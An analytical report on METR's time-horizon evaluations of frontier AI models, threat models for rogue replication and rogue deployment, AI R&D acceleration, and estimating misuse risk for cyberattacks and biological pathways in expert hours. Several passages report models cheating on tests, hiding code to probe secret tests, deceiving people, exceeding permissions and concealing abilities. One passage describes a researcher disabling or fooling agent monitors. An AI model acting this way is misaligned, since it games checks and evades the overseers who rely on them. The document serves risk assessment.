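METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 and estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR considered three threats: automation of AI research, strategic sabotage and rogue replication. In rogue replication, an AI system acquires and keeps the computers and money it needs to run, and evades attempts to shut it down.

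METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor "incremental" development beyond it was likely to make research automation or rogue replication possible. It defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.5 (from 94 minutes to 137), so METR's conclusion covered models with horizons of up to about 3 hours 20 minutes. But the definition was partly circular, because METR used it to imply that small improvements would be safe without estimating how soon a large one might arrive.

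METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions that METR could not answer by testing the model. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident in its measurements.

### The argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

For its next evaluation, in November 2025, METR replaced "incremental development" with a period of six months. It left out sabotage, because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover. Its argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had five premises:

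1. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, which fitted the existing trend.
2. If the trend continued, OpenAI's models would have a horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and most other ways of projecting the trend also gave an upper limit below 20 hours.
3. An agent with a horizon below 20 hours would probably be unable to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to carry out rogue replication.
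4. If an AI can do neither, the risk that AI takes over from humans is probably low.
5. OpenAI's statements about how it trained and used the model were true.

METR checked the measured horizon in several ways. Counting the model's cheating as success would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. With both changes, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only 17.4 hours. METR also used two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. The model or an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each one.

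To make the forecast, METR used a bootstrap to generate many plausible combinations of the model's current horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons, then extended each combination into the future. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using equally capable models internally before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile for each date. The result for April was about five times the measured horizon, or 2.3 doublings. Over seven months (five until April plus the 60 days), that is a doubling about every three months.

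METR's upper limit was higher than its tasks could clearly measure. To find the longest horizon the suite could register, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR might not have been able to distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a slightly shorter horizon.

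### Why 20 hours seemed safe

METR's examples of work that would take a software engineer more than 20 hours include rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it and making the servers that run a language model robust to hardware failures. Under its forecast, agents would still fail at such work more than half of the time. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about five hours.

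The tenfold limit depends on how much checking people have to do. If a person still spends a share c of the original working time on reviewing and correcting the AI's work, the greatest possible speed-up is

1/c

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires checking to take no more than 10% of the original time. If checking takes 20%, the speed-up is at most fivefold, however fast the AI works. METR thought that reviewing AI-written code in detail would take more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, and that unreliable agents would need such review.

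METR also relied on the difference between test results and practical usefulness. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, when the best horizons were about an hour, METR had found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source developers using AI. Rogue replication seemed harder than these tasks because fraud investigators and police would be trying to stop the agent.

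These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a 20-hour horizon was too short to enable either threat. But METR had no experiment that converted a horizon into a research speed-up or a chance of surviving a shutdown. It got the 20-hour figure by extending the trend, then judged that agents at that level would not be capable enough.

### What OpenAI had to vouch for

OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. It knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and it said it had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically. It did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security functions without some human oversight. It also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit.

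METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report, though METR said their review had not changed its conclusions.

METR trusted its measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon partly because the horizon was short. It thought the model was too unreliable on long tasks to deceive evaluators without leaving evidence. This reason weakens as horizons increase, so a very capable model could lead METR to underestimate its horizon, which a weaker model probably could not do.

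### How the forecast turned out

METR made its forecast for OpenAI's models, so the table separates them from Anthropic's. Each date is when METR added the model to its chart or published its evaluation. The estimates for GPT-5.4 come from a news report by Smith, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | About 6.5 hours |
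| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 6.5 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours, or about 13 if cheating counts as success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | May 2026 | No reliable figure |

The forecast held for the OpenAI models that METR measured by April. GPT-5.4's time horizon was well below 13 hours 25 minutes under METR's normal scoring and slightly below it even when cheating counted as success. But GPT-5.5 had no published horizon, so this check leaves out one of the most relevant models.

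GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to assess. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, about 60 days after late April, which puts the model at the edge of the forecast under METR's allowance for internal use. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. When METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks and got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

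METR had also changed its task suite since the forecast, and the new suite lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. The same increase in the worst case would have raised the April limit to almost 21 hours. The later models therefore faced a stricter test than METR intended, and they passed it under the normal scoring. The change also means that the 20-hour limit was safe only for horizons measured on the old suite.

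Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February, close to METR's worst case for OpenAI in April. The forecast covered only OpenAI, so this does not refute it, but a regulator who used OpenAI's trend to estimate risk from the whole industry would have had very little margin left. METR later estimated that the time horizon of leading models released since 2024 doubled every 89 days, about the same as the three months implied by its worst case for OpenAI.

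Work outside the task suite provides stronger evidence against the forecast. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that in early 2026 agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to check, such as reimplementing an existing program. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they succeeded at some that would take people weeks. This work resembles rebuilding a Flash game by playing it, one of the tasks METR had expected agents to fail more often than not.

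### Which premises survive above 20 hours

In 2025, METR argued that models with a time horizon below 20 hours were safe enough. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a horizon of about a working week, so the argument cannot be used for current models. The longer horizon does not show that these models can automate research or replicate themselves, because METR's argument covered only models below 20 hours.

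If people must check the AI's work, this could still limit the speed-up, whatever the AI's time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. People may need to check such a model's work more carefully as its tasks get longer, because there are more places to hide a shortcut. Human checking would stop limiting the speed-up only if other AI systems could do it reliably.

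METR's claim that productivity gains lag far behind test results is now weaker. METR (2026) tried to repeat its developer study, but many people refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured gain too low. METR thought developers were likely getting a larger speed-up in early 2026 than a year before, but could not measure it reliably.

Anthropic's internal data also suggest a substantial gain, though well short of tenfold. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used an economic model in which a researcher divides time between coding and other work. Under one standard assumption about how far one kind of work can replace the other, the researcher's speed-up U is

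U = 8^β

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. The speed-up is twofold if β is a third and about 2.8-fold if β is a half. Even someone who did nothing but code would become only eight times as productive. These figures are too high if the additional code is less useful than the code people wrote before.

The case against rogue replication has held up better. In the 2026 progress report, METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an adversary's actions than at ordinary engineering. An agent would need the first three skills to keep its computers while people tried to shut it down. This evidence concerns those skills directly, so it would still count if the same agent had a software horizon of 40 or 100 hours.

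Later evidence has most weakened the premise that a model is unlikely to hide its abilities, since Astra could do so undetected in OpenAI's adversarial tests. METR's researchers have also found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the environment looks fake.

### From horizons to means, motive and opportunity

METR changed its approach before horizons had clearly passed 20 hours. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. This is easier to carry out than the rogue replication considered in 2025, because the agents could begin on computers they can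 already access.

METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, the harmful actions the agents are able to take, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used agents internally. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

METR assessed the agents' motive from their behavior in practice. The agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when that helped them finish a hard task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

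Opportunity depends on the companies' safeguards. With modest effort, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought the same attack would be very hard for current models, which have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems.

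METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment and might have tried to. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion covers the same months as the forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI was one of the four companies. The two judgements are compatible, because a small deployment that the company can shut down is not a takeover. But no time-horizon measurement could have revealed the risk METR found, because that risk depended as much on the agents' willingness to deceive and the quality of the monitoring as on the agents' ability.

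The new method requires much more cooperation from companies than measuring a time horizon does. Measuring a horizon requires only access to the model, so an evaluator can do it without the developer's help once the model is public. With the new method, each participant could redact non-public details and could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

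### Measuring the acceleration directly

METR also began to measure how much AI was speeding up research. In 2025, it had inferred this partly from the time horizon. This matters for policy because doubling the rate of progress is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

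In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

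METR carried out this review as part of a larger assessment, for which staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. METR also compared the growth of Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index since October 2025 with their earlier growth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results from the assessment:

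| Estimate | Change in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The rest may have come from other changes in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training.

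The interval for the acceleration is much narrower than the one for Opus 4.6's horizon. Its upper end is less than twice its lower end, while the upper end of the horizon's interval is twelve times its lower end. But the acceleration interval still includes the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold, so METR could not tell from its measurement whether the company had crossed that threshold. Anthropic's redactions also prevent other researchers from checking the estimate properly.

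Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, emphasised that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration from increasing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was uncertain how this progress related to wider abilities. Anthropic's benchmarks were also increasingly saturated.

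METR reached more cautious conclusions about individual models. It thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on easily verified tasks, but considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and background information about trends, using its own tests only as a supplement.

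### A speed-up on one research task

In November 2026, METR tried a cheaper way to measure how much a new model helps researchers. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose).

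People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up (8/4.4). Every participant had an AI model, so METR avoided the problem of developers who refuse to work without one.

The result shows how much better one model is than the other, but not how much either helps compared with working alone. For example, if Opus 4.6 made this work 1.5 times as fast as unaided work, Fable 5 would make it about 2.7 times as fast. The pilot used only one task, with an easily measured result, while research also includes choosing what to work on. Still, a series of these comparisons could show how uplift changes from one model to the next, which a time horizon cannot show directly.

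### Hours in Anthropic's policy

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic treated reaching this checkpoint as an early sign of progress towards automated research.

Anthropic's models went through this range within about five months, judging by METR's 50% horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of just over two hours in September 2025, Opus 4.5 almost five hours in November, and Opus 4.6 twelve hours in February 2026. However, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is still below the range.

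Anthropic's current threshold uses the cost of replacing its research staff with AI and the overall rate of progress, neither of which it expresses in hours. Both measure something closer to the harm than a software time horizon does. But the rate of progress gives less warning, because the company can observe a doubling only after research has accelerated. A two-to-eight-hour checkpoint gives warning too early, because models passed it long before METR saw any sign that they could run AI research by themselves.

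### The horizon of an automated researcher

A horizon-based threshold for automated research would need an estimate of the horizon at which AI can replace researchers. METR's judgement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies that this horizon is above 20 hours. In an exercise listed in METR's *Notes*, its researchers pretended to have AI systems with horizons of about 200 hours, or five working weeks, and imagined how they would work with them. This suggests that the researchers did not expect AI with a 200-hour horizon to replace them.

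Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research imply very different time horizons. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement before November 2027. If horizons double every 4.3 months from 40 hours in September 2026, they will reach a little over two working months in November 2027 and about 1,350 working years by mid-2032. If they double every seven months instead, they will reach about 19 working years by mid-2032.

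The two forecasts describe slightly different events, and Kwa made his before most of 2026's progress. But even the two estimates for 2032 differ by a factor of about 70, only because they assume different doubling times. A regulator who wanted to set a threshold in hours for automated research could find support for anything from two months to many human careers.

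## Converting the steps of a harmful project into expert hours

Threat models for misuse rarely include how many hours the work would take. A time horizon is measured in expert hours, so someone must first estimate how long an expert would need for each part of an attack before anyone can tell whether a 16-hour horizon is enough for it.

### From a list of steps to a probability

The conversion has four stages:

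1. List the steps of the project and record which ones depend on others. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a security company's test of AI models on simulated attacks, does this with attack trees, which set out the conditions an attacker has to meet before each step.
2. Estimate how long each step would take an expert who knows the field but is new to the particular target. METR times people of this kind, so the estimates and the horizon will be in the same unit.
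3. Mark the steps that someone could split into independent pieces, try again after a failure, check before moving on, or leave to a person.
4. Compare each step left to the agent with the agent's horizon for that kind of work, then combine the probabilities.

The third stage can change the answer more than the hour estimates do. For example, if people do the hardest step themselves, the agent's horizon has to cover only the remaining steps.

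### A 40-hour project

Suppose an abstract project involves 40 hours of expert work and an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Under the simplified curve, the agent succeeds on a task of t hours with probability 16/(16 + t).

If the project is one indivisible task, the agent has a 29% chance of finishing it (16/56). If it consists of five independent 8-hour steps that must all succeed, the agent has a 67% chance on each step (16/24) and a 13% chance on all five (0.67⁵). If the agent can try each step up to three times, and someone can tell whether an attempt worked, its chance rises to 96% on each step (1 − 0.33³) and 83% on all five.

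| How the 40 hours are arranged | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One indivisible task | 29% |
| Five 8-hour steps, one attempt each | 13% |
| Five 8-hour steps, up to three checked attempts each | 83% |
| One 32-hour step and four 2-hour steps, one attempt each | 21% |
| One 32-hour step and four 2-hour steps, up to three checked attempts each | 70% |
| Five 8-hour approaches, any one of which is enough | 99.6% |

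The total is 40 hours in every row, so the total alone does not determine the agent's chance of success. A longer project can also be easier than a shorter one. The agent would have an 85% chance of finishing 80 hours of work split into twenty 4-hour steps with three checked attempts each, compared with 29% for the indivisible 40-hour task.

Dividing the work into five steps lowers the chance of success from 29% to 13% because the steps are assumed to be independent. An agent that gets through the first eight hours of a single long task is probably well suited to that task, so it is more likely to get through the rest. With independent steps, success on one doesn't make success on the next more likely. If all five steps depended on the same skill, so that the agent would succeed at either all of them or none, its chance would be 67%. The chance for a real project is probably somewhere between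 13% and 67% before any retries.

The chance of success also depends on whether the agent can keep its progress after a failed step. It is 83% with three attempts at each of the five steps, but 35% with three attempts at the whole project, starting from the beginning each time.

### When another attempt helps

The 83% figure assumes that retries are independent, but METR's agents usually get the same result each time they try a task. Suppose the agent always succeeds at half of all 8-hour steps, always fails at a sixth, and succeeds half of the time at the remaining third. It still has a 67% chance of succeeding at a randomly chosen step. Three attempts raise that only to 79%, which gives a 31% chance of completing the project. With unlimited attempts, the chance of completing the project would still be only 40%, because the agent always fails at some steps.

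Steps can also become harder when they are part of a longer job. Zhao found this even for arithmetic steps that did not depend on each other's results. If this effect lowered the chance of success on each 8-hour step from 67% to 57%, the chance of completing all five steps on the first attempt would fall from 13% to 6%. Giving an agent the steps one at a time might therefore work better than giving it the whole project.

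Checking is easiest when a computer reports the error. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs that made a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure. Some of the programs did not run at first, but a human assistant passed the error messages back to the model, which fixed each problem on the first try. All three experiments then worked. The model had done worse in simulation, where it had to check its own work and did not always do so thoroughly.

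A failed attempt may also alert the target or the police. Suppose that each failure in the five-step project has a 20% chance of ending the whole project. The chance of completing a step within three attempts is then

0.67 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.27²) = 89%

Here 0.27 is the chance that an attempt fails without ending the project (0.33 × 0.8). The chance of completing all five steps falls from 83% to 56%, or to 32% if half of all failures end the project. A checker who overlooks one failure in five also lowers the chance to 56%, because the project then continues with a faulty part.

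### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

AISI has measured how well models carry out whole attacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the estimate does not include the time needed to get in.

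Each run in the table was limited to 100 million tokens. The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI published the results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview. The last two rows come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), in which AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3.

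| Model | Runs that completed the attack | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had listed no newer range results by late October, so there is no figure for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the completion rates somewhat less certain.

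Results from a cyber range can be converted into horizons, but only imprecisely. Under the simplified curve, an agent that completes a 20-hour task in seven of ten runs has a 50% horizon of about 47 hours (20 × 0.7/0.3). But with only ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, which corresponds to a horizon between 11 hours and more than 250. A cyber range is more useful as a direct test of one kind of attack than as a way to estimate a horizon.

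Small differences in reliability add up over 32 steps. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would need to succeed at 93% of them to complete one run in ten, and at 98.9% to complete seven in ten. In practice, models tend to get stuck. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI could not tell whether models stall because they lack the skill for one step or because they cannot keep a long attack going. An attacker could make up for a missing skill by finding help with that step, but if the agent cannot keep a long attack going, the attacker would have to divide up the work or supervise the agent.

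A hard step can also prevent a test from measuring what a model could do later in an attack. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself. The later version completed this range in three of ten attempts.

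Irregular found that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore overestimate the chance of completing the whole project, unless coordination is included as a separate step. Coordination matters even more in longer operations, which can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Irregular also reports that a group of AI agents recently carried out an entire intrusion over several days.

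### How much the agent may spend

No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An attacker with 100 million tokens would therefore do much better with one long run than with ten runs of 10 million tokens each, none of which would be likely to finish.

The longer a task would take a person, the more tokens an agent needs to complete it. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. An estimate in expert hours therefore also gives a rough idea of the token budget, though this relationship comes from cyber and software tasks and varies considerably between them.

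Raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best 80% cyber horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The corresponding 50% horizons under the simplified curve are 8 and 56 hours. With one attempt per step, an agent would have a 3% chance of completing five 8-hour steps under the lower limit and a 51% chance under the higher one.

The same curve predicts that the agent with the larger budget would succeed at a 20-hour attack 74% of the time (56/76), which is close to the best result on The Last Ones. It predicts 29% for the smaller budget, but no model completed the range with so few tokens. A horizon measured on short tasks can therefore mislead about a long attack if the agent would run out of tokens before finishing.

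Many attackers could easily afford the tokens. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten runs with either would cost less than $1,000. But Opus 4.6 never completed the range, and a more capable model could cost more.

### What a defended network would change

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. It also contains a path deliberately put there for the attacker to find. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to do so. They did not test it against a well-defended network.

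Kimi K3 completed one run in ten. If attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. If each failure had a 20% chance of permanently locking the attacker out, the chance of success would fall to 34%. With a 50% chance of lockout, it would fall to 18%. Defenders who lock attackers out after failures can thus make an unreliable agent much less dangerous without making any step of the attack take longer.

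On the other hand, a failed attack may make the next agent's attack easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same system. If defenders only partly repair the damage, a second attacker may need to complete only the last few steps.

### Biological pathways

There appears to be no comparable published estimate, in expert hours, for a whole biological pathway. Researchers have instead estimated how many people could complete each stage. For example, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. It starts with the number of people who have a certain education, then estimates what share could do the laboratory work, would avoid being stopped, would want to try, and would cause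 an epidemic.

Righetti estimated that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could do the laboratory work, compared with 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. An AI system that was a good laboratory coach and could help plan the operation would raise these shares to 40% and 11%. The annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if nobody took further precautions. The 90% range for the higher figure is wide, from 0.15% to about 13%, because most of the inputs are judgements.

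These percentages cannot be converted into hours because they do not show whether the people who fail would need another week, another year or a different teacher. The model also treats AI mainly as a coach for a person, while a time horizon measures what an agent can do by itself.

Liu and colleagues come closer to what the conversion needs, since each of their three tasks corresponds to a step on a possible route to harm. They recommend that benchmarks cover such a route step by step, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing all of it. But their tasks cover only part of the route, and because of the time limit, the biologists' times are not good estimates of how long the steps take an expert.

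Data on whole projects is better for software than for biology. Koch and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 software projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They describe existing biology benchmarks as mostly short question-and-answer tests or isolated analyses. To estimate hours for a biological project, researchers could time experts on harmless work that requires similar skills, though they would still need to decide which results to keep confidential.

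### Obstacles that expert hours leave out

Some steps take a long time but little work. A person may spend ten minutes placing an order and then wait three weeks for the delivery, or spend an hour preparing an experiment that runs for days. An agent cannot make the delivery arrive sooner, however long its horizon. Physical work also needs a person or a suitable robot. Even with a robot, the experiments by Liu and colleagues needed a human assistant to tell the model where the materials were and run its programs on the robot.

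Tacit skill, which people learn through practice and can't easily write down, is more controversial. Righetti treats it as one of the main barriers to making a virus, but Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on it as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the necessary skill, but we can't infer from one success in chemistry how many others would fail or how hard the equivalent work in biology would be.

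An estimate in hours also assumes that the person already has the necessary access and money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists these separately from skill. An employee of a restricted laboratory might need no time to get into the building, while an outsider might never get in. Zhang's funding tiers range from below $1,000 to above $10 million. Zhang also cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. A step that requires a $5 million facility would therefore stop almost all such groups, even if an expert could do the work there in an afternoon.

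The estimate also depends on whose hours it uses. Suppose a step takes an expert 4 hours and a novice 40. The agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing it (16/20), because METR bases horizons on experts' times. An analyst who used the novice's time would get 29% and underestimate the danger. Using the time of a team that already knows the target would overestimate it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a step that takes such a team 8 hours could take an expert new to the target 40 to 144 hours. The agent's chance would then be between 29% and 10%, not 67%.

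Some large jobs are collections of small ones, such as looking for a flaw in 1,000 programs that each take an expert an hour. By METR's definition, each is a one-hour task, so the agent would have a 94% chance of succeeding on each. An attacker could run many copies of the agent at once, and if a single flaw is enough, only one copy has to succeed.

### Calendar time

Zhang also classifies attackers by how long they pursue a harmful goal, including preparation time. Zhang calls this attribute "time horizon", but unlike an AI agent's time horizon, it is measured in calendar time. Its five tiers range from less than 24 hours to six months or more.

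For physical attacks, Zhang based the tiers on 272 US terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016. About 5% of the plans took less than a day, one in five took ten days or less, and 98% ended within three years. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the security company Mandiant's data on how long intruders went undetected in a network. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and 12% lasted longer than six months. The terrorism data cover preparation while the cyber data cover the attack itself, so Zhang treats both as rough guides.

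A plot's duration can overstate the expert hours it requires, because the attacker may have spent most of that time waiting, working at another job or recovering from mistakes. Six months contain about 1,040 working hours (26 weeks of 40 hours), and treating a six-month plot as a 1,040-hour task would give the agent with a 16-hour horizon only a 1.5% chance of completing it (16/1,056). If the hardest step takes an expert 8 hours, the agent has a 67% chance of completing that step (16/24).

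A short attack can also depend on a task that takes much longer. An intruder might spend only two days in a network but use an exploit that took an expert 200 hours to develop. The agent would have about a 7% chance (16/216) of developing that exploit, even though the intrusion falls in one of Zhang's shortest tiers.

Calendar time matters to the conversion mainly because it limits the number of attempts. If an agent works four times as fast as an expert, it can attempt a 20-hour attack 67 times in 14 days. On an unguarded network, an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once, if the attempts were independent. If each failure had a 20% chance of permanently locking the agent out, its chance of success would be only about 36%, and more time would hardly raise it.

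## Whether misuse needs long autonomous tasks

A person who wants to cause harm can manage the project alone and ask an AI model only short questions. The project may take months, even if an expert could answer each question in a few minutes. A model with a short time horizon could therefore be dangerous while falling below a threshold of 16 or 40 hours.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half on METR's software tasks. In early 2025, it outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). If good answers to such questions were all that an attacker lacked, the danger existed more than a year before any model reportedly reached a horizon of a working week.

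How much this objection matters depends on how the attacker uses AI. Four kinds of misuse need separate treatment:

- Advice: a person does the work and asks a model for help.
- Mass production: a model does a short task, such as writing a fraudulent message, thousands of times.
- Specialised tools: a person uses a model that makes one kind of calculation, such as designing a protein, and cannot act by itself.
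- Delegated campaigns: an agent carries out most of a long operation for a person.

Time horizon matters most for delegated campaigns. It is a poor indicator of the risk from advice or mass production, and it is relevant to specialised tools only indirectly, through coding agents, which can now build some of them.

### Answers to virology questions

Virologists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a new AI model on the 107 questions without images. It describes the VCT as a measure of knowledge relevant to misuse, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

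*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could get this kind of knowledge from AI. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On the VCT, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%.

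Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks on a computer. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

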